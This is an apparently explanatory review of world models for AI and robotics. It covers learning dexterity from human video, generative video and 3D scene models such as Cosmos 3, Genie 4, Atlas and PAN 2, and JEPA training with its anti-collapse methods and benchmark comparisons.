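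### Treating the hand as a robot

Most recent robot studies measure how the hands moved instead of inferring a code. Zheng and colleagues' procedure is typical. Software first estimates how the head camera moved through the room, then locates 21 points on each hand. Combining the two gives the wrist's path, which the researchers express relative to its starting point so that head movement cancels out. An optimisation program then converts the finger positions into angles for the 22 joints of a robot hand. This puts human video in the same format as robot data, so a network can train on both.

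The network is usually a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that developers build from a vision-language model. A policy is not a world model, so these studies are evidence about human video as a source of data, and only some of them test prediction. The models also still need data from robots. *EgoVLA* (2025), an early example, could not control a robot until its developers trained it further on robot demonstrations.

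### How much human video helps robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested whether its robots could learn something new from video of people. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks, each with an element missing from the robot data. They then trained the company's π0.5 model further on equal shares of human video and robot data from the most similar task.

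| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, the third gives a score for correctly placed objects, and the fourth gives sorting accuracy. Human video was nearly as useful as a similar amount of new data from the robot itself for the egg and dresser tasks, but robot data was clearly better for clearing the table.

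These gains depended on the model's earlier training on varied robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions trained on less varied robot data, and human video did not help those trained on a quarter of the full variety or less. The representations of human and robot scenes were separate in versions with little robot training, and overlapped more as the variety grew. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, forecasts that the field will move towards learning dexterity mainly from human video, with robot data as "a thin alignment layer". The Physical Intelligence results complicate that forecast, because a few hours of human video worked there only after the model had trained on a very large collection of robot data.

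Zheng and colleagues at Nvidia took the opposite approach, using a lot of human video and little robot data. They trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human video and then on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle and transferring liquid with a syringe. Four of the tasks had 100 demonstrations each and the fifth, rolling up a shirt, had 20. As the amount of human video increased, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The score includes partial credit, so it is not a success rate. For example, a robot earns 0.1 for grasping the bottle even if it does not remove the cap.

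They also measured how well each model predicted hand movements in human video it had not trained on, and fitted the error with

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

where D is the amount of human video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D counts thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Each doubling of the data removes the same amount, about 0.002, so every further improvement needs twice as much video as the last. The curve showed no sign of flattening within this range.

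An extra training stage used 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, recorded from matching viewpoints. It let the robot attempt a new task after one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations for each object. The robot scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles. The paper calls these success rates, although its appendix describes another score that gives partial credit. Models failed when their training left out either the large collection of human data or the matched stage.

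A more controlled comparison found much smaller gains. Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data and the amount of training fixed and increased the human video from about 18 hours to 1,850. After further training on a simulated robot, a vision-language-action model's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and a world action model's rose from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each rate comes from 240 trials, so the gains are only 13 and 14 extra successes, and either one alone could be due to chance. There was stronger evidence of improvement in predicting the wrist's path in recordings from a real robot, where the error fell by about a fifth for both models.

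The variety of the training data may matter more than the number of hours. When Yuan and colleagues trained on EgoDex alone, the wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as when they trained on a slightly smaller mixture of several collections. They do not make clear whether the robot data was the same in both cases, so variety may not be the only cause of the difference.

Training on human video can also make a robot perform worse. In 1,800 trials on a real two-armed robot, Li and colleagues compared imitation, in which the network learns only to reproduce movements, with world action models, which also had to predict how the scene would change. People tend to hold a cup from the side, while the robot's gripper approaches from the front. A network trained to imitate both human and robot movements produced human-like movements that the robot could not carry out, and it did worse on two of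 three tasks than a network trained on robot data alone. When a prediction task was added, the same human video helped, provided that the network did not have to predict pixels. Predicting image features worked best for unfamiliar objects and scenes, and predicting stabilised 3D motion worked best for familiar ones.

This experiment provides the most direct support in these studies for learning to predict from observation. A person and a robot may move a cup differently, but the cup ends up on the saucer in both cases, so knowledge of the effect transfers more easily than knowledge of the movement. However, the predictor served only to improve the representations during training. The robots did not run it while acting, so the experiment does not test planning.

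### Whether dexterity needs touch

The best-known objection to all of this comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who led a humanoid robot group at MIT and later founded Rethink Robotics. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) criticises the robot makers Figure and Tesla for planning to teach their humanoids manual skills from video of people at work. He argues that such video, however many hours are collected, records where the hands went but not what they felt, and that teleoperation adds at most a little crude touch data.

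Brooks argues that earlier networks succeeded because people had chosen the right input for them, not because they learned from huge amounts of raw data. In speech recognition, engineers first split the sound into frequency bands, using methods that came from decades of telephone research into what listeners need to hear. In his view, video of hands is the wrong input for learning dexterity. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, but his argument does not depend on it.

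Video of a hand holding a cup may not show how hard the fingers press. To hold a cup between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least W/(2μ), where W is the cup's weight and μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5, a nearly empty cup weighing 3 newtons requires 3 newtons from each finger, and a full one weighing 6 newtons requires 6. If the cup is rigid and opaque, the two grips look identical on video. A robot that copies the finger positions may drop the full cup, and one that always squeezes hard enough for the full cup may crush a paper one.

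Brooks also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on why robots so often fold towels in demonstrations. Folding cloth takes little force, the robot's camera can show whether the grip is good, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Success at folding is therefore weak evidence of dexterity.

The Nvidia results are the strongest reply, because handling cards, bottle caps and syringes leaves much less room for error than handling towels. The robot relied on three cameras, and the researchers describe no touch sensors. But for most tasks, the training data also included 100 demonstrations by the robot itself, which can teach force indirectly. The policy outputs a target angle for each finger joint, and if those angles would put the fingertips slightly inside a cup, the motors press harder. Human video provides no such targets, because a person's fingers stop at the surface. Several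 failures also involved contact. For example, the robot sometimes lost its grip on the bottle after removing the cap.

Other results fit Brooks's argument better. Kareer and colleagues did not try to learn when to open and close the gripper from human video, because it is hard to judge how far a hand is open while it holds something. Their model learned this only from robot data, and the human video mainly taught it where things go. Li and colleagues say that learning a new kind of movement from human video is not yet possible. Yuan and colleagues found that a hundred times more human video improved predictions of the wrist's path but did not consistently improve predictions for the fingers.

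The finger result has other possible explanations. Yuan and colleagues suspect errors in the hand tracking and differences between human and robot hands. They also represented finger movements by fingertip positions, which gave Zheng and colleagues inconsistent results because small errors produced impossible joint angles. Yuan and colleagues used less than a tenth as much human video as Nvidia did. An experiment that adds touch sensors and changes nothing else would distinguish these explanations from Brooks's, but none of these four studies included one.

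Some researchers have begun to record touch along with video. *Ego2Real* (2026), for example, trains two-handed robots on egocentric demonstrations that include both. Video is attractive largely because millions of people already film what they do. Hardly anyone records what their fingers feel, so each hour of touch data needs a person wearing special equipment.

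## Training a model to generate future video and 3D scenes

Developers can train a network to continue video, with or without recorded actions. A generative world model outputs the predicted future as video, sound or a 3D scene that a person can inspect. Most video systems repeat the cycle of encoder, predictor and decoder from the first section. In each cycle, they take in the user's latest action and generate frames that become part of the input for the next cycle.

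### Compressing and predicting frames

One second of video at 1280 by 704 pixels and 24 frames a second has 21.6 million pixels, most of them nearly identical to their neighbours. The encoder in *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's newest family of world models, reduces each block of 32 by 32 pixels and four frames to one token, which here is a list of numbers rather than a word fragment. That second of video becomes 6 time steps of 40 × 22 tokens, or 5,280 tokens. Nvidia took the encoder from Alibaba's video generator Wan2.2 and left it unchanged while training the predictor.

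A model can generate video by predicting one token at a time, as an LLM does. The encoder then has to represent each patch as an entry from a fixed list, so that the network can give every entry a probability and draw one. The main alternative is denoising, also called diffusion, which starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into frames. According to *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026), Nvidia's first Cosmos release included models of both types, trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos 3 writes text one token at a time and generates video, sound and actions by denoising.

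To train a network this way, developers mix the true representation of the next frames, x, with random noise, ε:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the true representation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t, the past frames and the action. It learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the true representation to the noise, by minimizing the squared error. To generate new frames, the system starts from pure noise and takes small steps against the predicted direction until t reaches 0. Cosmos 3 uses this version, called flow matching.

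Starting from noise lets the system produce one of several possible futures. Suppose a pushed cup is equally likely to stay upright (x = 0) or fall (x = 1). If a network must output one number, 0.5 gives the smallest average squared error, but on screen it would look like two faint cups overlapping. The model of Aw and colleagues in the second section produced blurry images for the same reason. Denoising also begins with an estimate near 0.5, but the random noise then moves the estimate toward one outcome. With noise from a standard bell curve, a mixture of 0.6 at t = 0.5 gives a 67% probability that the cup has fallen. If the mixture is still 0.6 at t = 0.2, the probability is 98%. Each run therefore ends with one sharp picture, and repeated runs produce both outcomes.

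Every denoising step requires another pass through the network, and a system that shows 24 frames a second has only 42 milliseconds for each frame. *Genie Sim PanoWorld* (2026), which generates indoor scenes, uses a network trained to take longer steps, so it needs 4 rather than the 10 its comparison version takes. Denoising also has to fill in every leaf and carpet fibre, whether or not it matters, which is part of why LeCun considers pixels the wrong target.

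### Adding the user's actions

A text-to-video generator such as OpenAI's discontinued Sora can produce a whole clip at once because it has the full request before it starts. The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model* describes a proposal by researchers at Peking University and elsewhere to exclude such systems from the definition of a world model because they receive no feedback from an environment. An interactive system has to generate a frame or a short group of frames, take in the next action and continue. Google DeepMind's Genie works this way, which is why Jack Parker-Holder, who leads research on it, called it "more of a language model than a classic video model" in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*.

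Cosmos 3 places an action token between the frames before and after the action. The token describes movement rather than motor commands. The camera and each hand or gripper have nine numbers, three for the change in position and six for the change in rotation. Further numbers give fingertip positions or how far the gripper is open. A car needs only the nine numbers for its own movement. Each kind of body has its own small conversion layer, and the rest of the network is the same for people, robots and cars.

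Nvidia trains one network for several jobs by changing which tokens receive noise. If the actions are clean and the future video is noisy, the network learns to predict the results of actions. If the video is clean and the actions are noisy, it learns inverse dynamics, which means inferring the actions from the video. OpenAI used a separate network for this when it labelled *Minecraft* video. If both are noisy, the network learns to propose an action together with its expected result, as a world action model does.

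Each frame in a Cosmos 3 clip can draw on every other frame, including later ones, so the user has to supply all of the clip's actions in advance. A user who changes their mind has to start a new clip from the last frames of the old one. Nvidia has also built DreamDojo, a live system based on Cosmos. It learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video with latent actions and then from data on a particular robot. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that DreamDojo's real-time version runs at 10 frames a second and stays stable for more than a minute.

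### Why memory is short and errors grow

When a user returns to a place after a minute, the system has to refer back to what it showed there before. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that their model must do this for the relevant earlier frames several times a second, while the history it has to search keeps growing.

Most of these systems are transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, which compare each new token with every token in memory. At Cosmos 3's rate of compression, a minute of video takes up about 317,000 tokens. Comparing the 880 tokens of one new time step with all of them takes about 279 million comparisons in every layer, and the system repeats these at each denoising step. Two minutes of memory would double the number of comparisons. Google DeepMind has not published the figures needed for this calculation for Genie, but any system that compares new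 tokens with past ones in this way has to limit how far back it goes.

Early systems had hardly any memory. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of *Minecraft* by Decart and Etched, generated each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024) noticed that the landscape changed whenever he looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, because a frame full of sky contains no information about the house next to the player. Genie 2, from December 2024, could keep track of some things that were out of view. Its theoretical limit was 60 seconds, but its worlds often broke down much earlier, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. Genie 3 stayed largely consistent for several minutes and had a visual memory of about one minute.

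The Indian Express reports that Genie 4, which Google DeepMind released to trusted testers in October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists "a few minutes" of continuous interaction. Genie 3 could already run for several minutes, so the two-minute figure most likely refers to the model's memory, and "a few minutes" to the length of a whole session.

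Memory also limits drift, the gradual departure of a generated world from its own earlier state. Suppose every new frame puts a doorway a tenth of a pixel too far left. After a minute at 24 frames a second, the doorway is 144 pixels out of place. If the errors went left and right at random, they would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be less than 4 pixels. Now suppose a frame still in memory shows the doorway correctly, and the system uses it to remove 1% of the accumulated error in each new frame. The doorway then never moves more than 10 pixels out of place, because at that distance the correction cancels the new error. Once the old frame drops out of memory, the correction ends and the doorway starts to drift again.

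The usual training method makes drift worse. During training, the model continues real video, but in use it continues its own output, which contains mistakes. It never trained on video with those mistakes, so its next frame is likely to be worse. Self Forcing, which *Code World Model* (2026) cites, reduces this gap between training and use by making the model continue its own output during training.

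*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 200 works on world models and lists common failures: objects appear or vanish without cause, shapes shift during long rollouts, and collisions look wrong. The same action can also have different results at different times. That may be a minor fault for someone exploring a fantasy landscape, but it is serious for a planner, which relies on the model to give the same probabilities whenever the state and action are the same.

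Google DeepMind acknowledges similar faults in Genie 4. Visual details can drift and objects may not persist, especially in long sessions, after several complicated text edits, or when the user moves around the scene. A room may therefore look different on a second visit. Legible text often appears only if the user included it in the description of the world, probably because letters depend on strokes a few pixels wide, so an error that would leave a tree recognizable can make a word unreadable. Genie 4 also struggles with interactions among several characters and cannot reproduce real places exactly.

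Wang and colleagues attribute the faults to these models sampling from the visual patterns in their training data instead of solving physical equations. That explains the bad collisions better than the changed rooms. A model with perfect physics would still put a cup in the wrong place if its memory no longer contained the frame in which the user moved it.

### Storing the scene in 3D

Developers can avoid this kind of forgetting by storing the scene outside the network. In Gaussian splatting, a common method, the scene consists of many small, soft-edged blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and transparency. Software calculates how the blobs look from the camera. The room stays the same over time because the software draws it from the same file, without a network having to generate it again.

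*Genie Sim PanoWorld* first generates a panoramic video, which shows all directions at once. A second network then reconstructs a 3D scene from the video's frames. Training that second network took eight days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 6,100 processor-hours. If the generated video contains a mistake, such as a chair with three legs, the mistake may become a permanent part of the 3D scene.

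A stored 3D scene stays the same unless another program updates it. If a user pushes a cup 4 centimetres, turns away and comes back after three minutes, a scene without such an update shows the cup in its original position. A model that relies on past frames can show the cup moving and keep it in the new position while the push remains in memory, but after that it might show the cup anywhere. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that Genie 3's worlds are far more dynamic and rich than stored 3D scenes because the model creates them frame by frame. They are comparing their own product with its rivals, but the difference is real, since water, smoke and people are hard to store as a fixed set of shapes.

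A stored scene also makes measurement easier. Software can calculate how far the cup is from the edge of the table, whereas a video model outputs only a picture of it. To do this, the software must also identify which 3D shapes belong to the cup. Wang and colleagues checked 163 systems, 25 of which build explicit 3D scenes or scenes that change over time. Only 6 of the 163 let a user look up an object's state or a physical parameter while the system runs, though conventional simulators routinely keep such values.

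Atlas, which World Labs announced in September 2026, combines the two approaches. Like Genie, it generates new views from earlier images, but it also assigns each image a position in 3D space. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) calls the resulting collection a "spatial context", which holds text, images, video and 3D data together. When the user specifies a camera position, the model draws on the images of that part of the scene, so a minute-old view of a doorway can be as useful as one from a second ago. Atlas can output an explicit 3D scene or up to a minute of video at 1440p, compared with Genie 3's 720p.

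In World Labs' example of a cottage garden, Atlas generated an aerial view from one photograph taken on the ground. The garden was accurate, but the rest was invented. With a second photograph, Atlas also showed the cottage next to the garden correctly, and with a third, the main house. World Labs says that two or three photographs are usually enough for a faithful reconstruction and that the model can use more than a hundred. These are the company's own claims about examples it selected. The examples mainly test whether Atlas can predict what a moving camera will see, which is easier than predicting what happens when something is pushed.

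*Evolve in Panorama, Render in View* (2026) stores the scene as a moving panorama and crops the user's view from it. The starting image is placed in the middle of the panorama, the unseen part is filled with noise, and a denoising network completes and animates the whole. A cat that walks out of view can therefore keep walking in the panorama, whereas a model that generates only the visible frame has to infer the cat's new position when the user turns around. A single panorama does not show anything hidden from its central point, so it cannot replace a full 3D scene when the user moves through the space, for example to look behind a sofa.

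### Pairing the video model with a language model

A model with 3D storage or a longer visual memory still needs a way to determine which events should happen. If a user asks for tea, for example, someone has to fill the kettle before pouring from it. Text describes such sequences well. Genie 4, PAN 2 and Cosmos 3 have all incorporated language models, in different ways.

In Genie 4, a language model directs the scene as it runs. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the scene, breaks tasks into steps, checks whether each step has happened, and changes the plan if the user intervenes. Gemini also adapts the user's requests to the scene and steers events between requests, according to a Google DeepMind article quoted by NDTV. In a robotics experiment, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote a detailed plan that Genie 4 received as captions while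 generating the video.

This checking resembles how a programming agent corrects itself after a failed test. It should help with missing steps, such as filling a kettle, because the director can ask for the step again. It is less likely to stop wallpaper from gradually changing, since a text instruction can hardly specify every detail of the pattern. Google DeepMind calls combining language models with pixel-level simulation a promising path, but has not published a comparison of Genie 4 with and without Gemini.

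MBZUAI has published such a comparison for PAN 2. Its predecessor, described in *PAN* (2025), already used a language model to update a compact state of the world and a video model to display it. MBZUAI argues that most video systems predict frames without keeping such a state. In PAN 2, the language model describes what will happen and when, and the video model renders the description. *PAN 2* (Xing, 2026) reports that the system completed 75.1% of individual steps and 34.0% of whole plans. Without either the language model or the video model's predictions, it completed no plans.

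The result shows that PAN 2 needs both parts, but the language model may be less useful for video systems in general than this result suggests. If PAN 2's video model learned to rely on detailed descriptions, it will do badly without them, even if another model trained on simple requests would work adequately.

The two completion rates also show how errors compound. If steps succeeded independently, a 75.1% success rate per step would give a 34.0% completion rate for plans of just under four steps. LeCun uses the same formula to argue against LLMs. Raising the success rate per step to 90% would lift the completion rate for the same plans to about two-thirds. Xing likewise expects completion rates to rise rapidly as steps become more reliable.

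PAN 2's lead over other systems is small. The Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, in *MBZUAI, LLM이 행동 시간표를 쓰고 29B 확산 모델이 영상으로 옮기는 오픈 월드* (2026), reports that PAN 2 came first of six models on whole plans in a test that its own developers designed, but its margin of 1.5 percentage points was within the normal variation between runs. MiniMax-H3 did better on single actions and in human ratings. PAN 2 produces clips of at most 20 seconds and does not respond live. MBZUAI has a separate research preview for live interaction, PAN Arcadia, which The Deep View says turns a still image into an environment that a user can navigate.

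Cosmos 3 combines the language and video parts in one network. Each layer has two sets of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One set is for understanding text and images, and the other is for generating video, sound and actions. In the two larger models, both sets started as copies of Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3-VL. The generating half can use information from the language half at every layer, but no information flows back. So the language half can influence the video but can't check it during generation the way Gemini does for Genie 4. To check the video, it would have to receive the finished clip as a new input.

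Joining the two halves unexpectedly gave the first frames garish colours and a checkerboard pattern, especially in the larger versions. Nvidia's researchers suspected that the network was treating the last word of the request and the first frame as neighbours in time because their position numbers were adjacent. They left a gap of 15,000 positions between the words and the frames, which made the boundary clearer.

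### Size and hardware

The developers differ greatly in how much they disclose about size and computing needs.

| System | Who can use it | Parameters | Computing needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 | Trusted testers at launch, then some Google subscribers and developers | Not given | Not given |
| Atlas | Selected partners | Not given | Not given |
| PAN 2 | Anyone with suitable hardware | 29 billion in the video model | 107.4 GiB of graphics memory at peak for a 20-second clip |
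| Cosmos 3 | Anyone with suitable hardware, for the two larger models | 4, 16 or 64 billion | About 128 GB for the largest model's parameters alone, at two bytes each |

The best clue to how much computing power Genie needs is Parker-Holder's description of its predecessor to heise online. Each button press travels over the network to a cluster of Google's own AI processors, which sends back the finished frame. He did not say how many processors serve one user, so nobody outside the company can estimate what an hour in a Genie world costs to run. World Labs says that Atlas improves as the company uses more computing power for training, but it gives no figures.

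Running PAN 2 at full speed on a single processor requires a data-centre chip with 141 GB of memory, according to PyTorchKR. Slower configurations, or ones split across processors, work with as little as 48 GB. WAM (2026), the Emirates' news agency, reported that MBZUAI had released the full training code, but PyTorchKR found that two stages of training were missing and that users have to supply the language model. Outsiders therefore cannot fully reproduce PAN 2, but they can run its video model and measure how quickly it drifts, which most cannot yet do with Genie 4 or Atlas.

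## Training a model to predict in an abstract representation

A model can predict only a representation of the future rather than generate it as video. LeCun has argued for this approach for years, mainly because much of what a camera records is unpredictable.

### The argument against predicting pixels

Suppose a ball lands on the ridge of a roof and is equally likely to roll left or right. A network trained with squared error to make a single prediction will produce a blurred image that averages the two outcomes and matches neither. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future will fail, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

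Diffusion models largely avoid this averaging problem because each run produces one sharp outcome. A weaker argument for abstract prediction remains, which is that generating video wastes effort on irrelevant detail. A video generator must also place every leaf on the tree behind the roof, and its training penalizes an error in a leaf as heavily as an equally large error in the ball.

Scardecchia and Yang (2026) isolated this problem in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, using an artificial world where each observation has 102 numbers. Two give the position of a dot, which moves exactly as the action specifies, and the other 100 are random noise that changes completely at every step. When they trained an encoder only to preserve the information needed to reconstruct the observation, it captured the dot reliably only if the representation was nearly as long as the observation.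 All 102 numbers vary by about the same amount, so omitting the dot adds no more error than omitting any two noise values. Real video contains much less pure noise, so the problem will usually be milder.

Generating the detail also takes time. Wang and colleagues report that a robot version of Meta's V-JEPA 2 plans an action in about 16 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates video.

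### How a JEPA learns

A joint-embedding predictive architecture trains on pairs of observations. Let x be what the system observes now, a the action, and y the observation that follows. With E for the encoder and P for the predictor, the loss is

L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

This is the squared distance between two lists of numbers: subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add up the squares. One training step works as follows:

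1. The encoder turns x into the representation E(x).
2. The predictor takes E(x) and the action, and outputs its forecast of the next representation.
3. The encoder turns the real next observation, y, into the target E(y).
4. The training program computes the loss and adjusts the networks to reduce it.

The action input is optional. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) provides three versions that each train on one graphics processor within a few hours. One compares two altered copies of the same image, one predicts the next frames of a video, and one predicts the result of an action. In the V-JEPA models, x is a video with some parts hidden, and the predictor receives the positions of the hidden parts instead of an action.

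A video generator's target is fixed because the next frame's pixels are already in the data. A JEPA's target is the output of its own encoder, so training can also reduce the loss by changing what the encoder records. If E(y) contains the position of every leaf, the predictor will keep getting the leaves wrong, and that error disappears if the encoder stops recording them. A JEPA can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant detail without anyone specifying what is irrelevant.

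However, the same process can discard information about the ball. If nothing in x reveals which way it will roll, the encoder can reduce the loss by no longer recording the side. If the representation does keep the side, a predictor that gives only one answer will again predict the average, this time a list of numbers halfway between those for "left" and "right". This is harmless unless the ball's direction matters, for example because there is a greenhouse on the left. Moving from pixels to representations therefore doesn't solve the averaging problem for uncertain events that affect a decision. Wang and colleagues mention a variational JEPA that predicts a distribution instead of a single answer, but its developers have so far supported it only with theory and toy experiments.

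### Collapse

The loss also has a useless solution. Suppose the encoder outputs the same list of numbers, c, for every observation, and the predictor outputs c whatever the action. The prediction error is then c − c = 0 on every example, but the model has learned nothing, because it represents a cup on a table the same way as a cup in pieces on the floor.

In complete collapse, the model gives every input the same representation. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes dimensional collapse, in which the representations still differ but use only a few of the available dimensions. Training by reconstruction prevents complete collapse because no decoder can produce two different pictures from the same representation. A JEPA has no decoder, so its developers need another way to prevent collapse.

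**A slowly updated target encoder.** The V-JEPA models use a second copy of the encoder to compute the target E(y). Instead of training this copy directly, the program moves its parameters slightly towards those of the main encoder after each step, for example by mixing 99.9% of the old value with 0.1% of the new one. The main encoder therefore can't reduce the loss by changing the target. This method works at large scale, but it needs memory for a second encoder and careful tuning of the update speed. Producing the same output for every input would still give zero loss, and researchers only partly understand why training usually avoids this. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

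**Variance and covariance penalties.** VICReg, which LeCun and two colleagues published in 2022, adds two penalties to the loss. The variance penalty looks at each number in the representation across a batch of observations. If s is that number's standard deviation, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − s)

A constant encoder has s = 0 and receives the full penalty. The covariance penalty discourages the numbers in a representation from carrying the same information. For example, if four observations have the representations (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1), each number varies enough, but the second only repeats the first. The covariance penalty pushes the representations towards an arrangement such as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

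The drawback is that developers must balance several terms. PLDM, an earlier world model that uses VICReg's penalties, has seven terms in its loss and six weights to set. Trying five values of each weight in every combination would take 15,625 training runs. The covariance penalty also compares every pair of numbers in a representation, so a representation of 2,048 numbers requires about 2 million comparisons.

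**Matching a Gaussian.** LeJEPA replaces these penalties with one called SIGReg, which pushes the representations towards a standard Gaussian, a round cloud of points that follows the same bell curve in every direction. Testing the cloud's shape directly is hard in hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects the points onto many random lines and measures how far they deviate from the bell curve along each one. Cramér and Wold proved that if the match is exact along every line, the whole cloud is a standard Gaussian. The four points that satisfied VICReg would fail this test, because each of their numbers is always 1 or −1.

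Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because developers usually don't know in advance what people will use a representation for. They prove that, for a fixed total amount of variation, simple read-out methods make the smallest errors on unknown tasks if the variation is equal in all directions. LeJEPA has a single weight to tune and needs no second encoder. With a large encoder and only a linear read-out, it reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

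Terver and colleagues compared the two penalties on CIFAR-10, a smaller test with ten categories. The best SIGReg version scored 91.0% and the best VICReg version 90.1%, so the choice made little difference when both were well tuned. Across all the settings they tried, SIGReg averaged 89.2% and VICReg 84.9%. SIGReg was therefore easier to tune, but its accuracy still fell to 27.2% when its weight was a hundred times lower than the best value. VICReg's worst setting scored 10%, the same as guessing.

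**Freezing the encoder.** Developers can also keep a pretrained encoder unchanged and train only the predictor. The encoder then can't collapse, but it also can't learn to record anything it originally missed.

### Whether the Gaussian is the right target

SIGReg has a theoretical defence and a recent critique. The defence comes from Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*. They imagine a world with a few true variables, such as the positions of objects, which an encoder sees only through complicated images. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) sets out how these variables have to change:

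z' = rz + √(1 − r²)η

Here r is between 0 and 1 and η is Gaussian noise, so each variable drifts back towards its average while the noise randomly pushes it away. In such a world, the best possible LeJEPA encoder recovers the true variables, apart from a rotation or reflection. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with steady dynamics and additive noise, this guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian.

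A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so it does no harm to a planner that only needs to get close to a goal. But *DSReg* (2026) points out that a single number in the rotated representation may mix several true variables. If a cup's position has a left-right and a forward-back coordinate, the representation might contain their sum and difference. A planner that has to keep the cup away from the left edge would first need to find out which combination of these numbers gives the left-right position. The proof also describes an idealised world in which variables drift back towards their averages, which doesn't happen when a cup falls and breaks.

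*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that SIGReg does not reach its target in practice and that the target is too strict anyway. Each representation is a vector, with a length and a direction. In SIGReg's target, a round Gaussian cloud, a vector's length does not depend on its direction. The prediction part of LeJEPA's loss links the two, so it works against SIGReg. The paper's alternative, PolarReg, controls lengths and directions separately and allows them to be related. The paper reports that PolarReg matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. If other groups confirm these results, they will weaken the claim that the Gaussian is optimal, though preventing collapse with a single penalty will remain a useful idea.

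### V-JEPA 2 and its successor

Meta used the JEPA method to train V-JEPA 2 (2025). According to Wang and colleagues, the model has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on over a million hours of internet video without action labels. Meta then trained an action-conditioned version on 62 hours of robot recordings.

V-JEPA 2 is good at recognising motion. On Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of actions such as pushing an object from left to right, it identifies the action correctly 77.3% of the time (comparison table in *UniJEPA*, Lanji, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The test suits a video model because a single frame often can't show which way an object is moving.

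*What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, on robot actions in a simulator. The researchers trained a small network to recover the robot's command from the representations of successive frames. The score, R², is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average command. A version of V-JEPA 2 with 304 million parameters scored 0.40, and a version of V-JEPA 2.1 with 87 million scored 0.44. After both encoders were trained further to infer actions, the scores rose to 0.84 and 0.82. V-JEPA 2.1 therefore did about as well with less than a third of the parameters, although these scores come from just four tasks that the models had not trained on.

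### LeWorldModel and its successors

LeWorldModel (Maes et al., March 2026) is much smaller, with about 15 million parameters, 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor. It is an action-conditioned model that combines the JEPA loss with SIGReg and learns directly from pixels and recorded actions. It represents each frame as a list of 192 numbers and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

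The researchers tested it on four simulated tasks. In Two-Room, a dot moves from one room to another. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target position. In Push-T, the system pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube in 3D. For each attempt, the system receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result has a representation similar to the picture's.

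The main comparisons are with PLDM and DINO-WM. DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million images. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) lists the success rates alongside those of its own faster version.

| Model | Safeguard against collapse | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | VICReg penalties and other terms | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% | 79.5% |
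| DINO-WM | Frozen encoder | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% | 84.8% |
| LeWorldModel | SIGReg | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% | 85.8% |
| Fast LeWorldModel | SIGReg | 98% | 88% | 96% | 80% | 90.5% |

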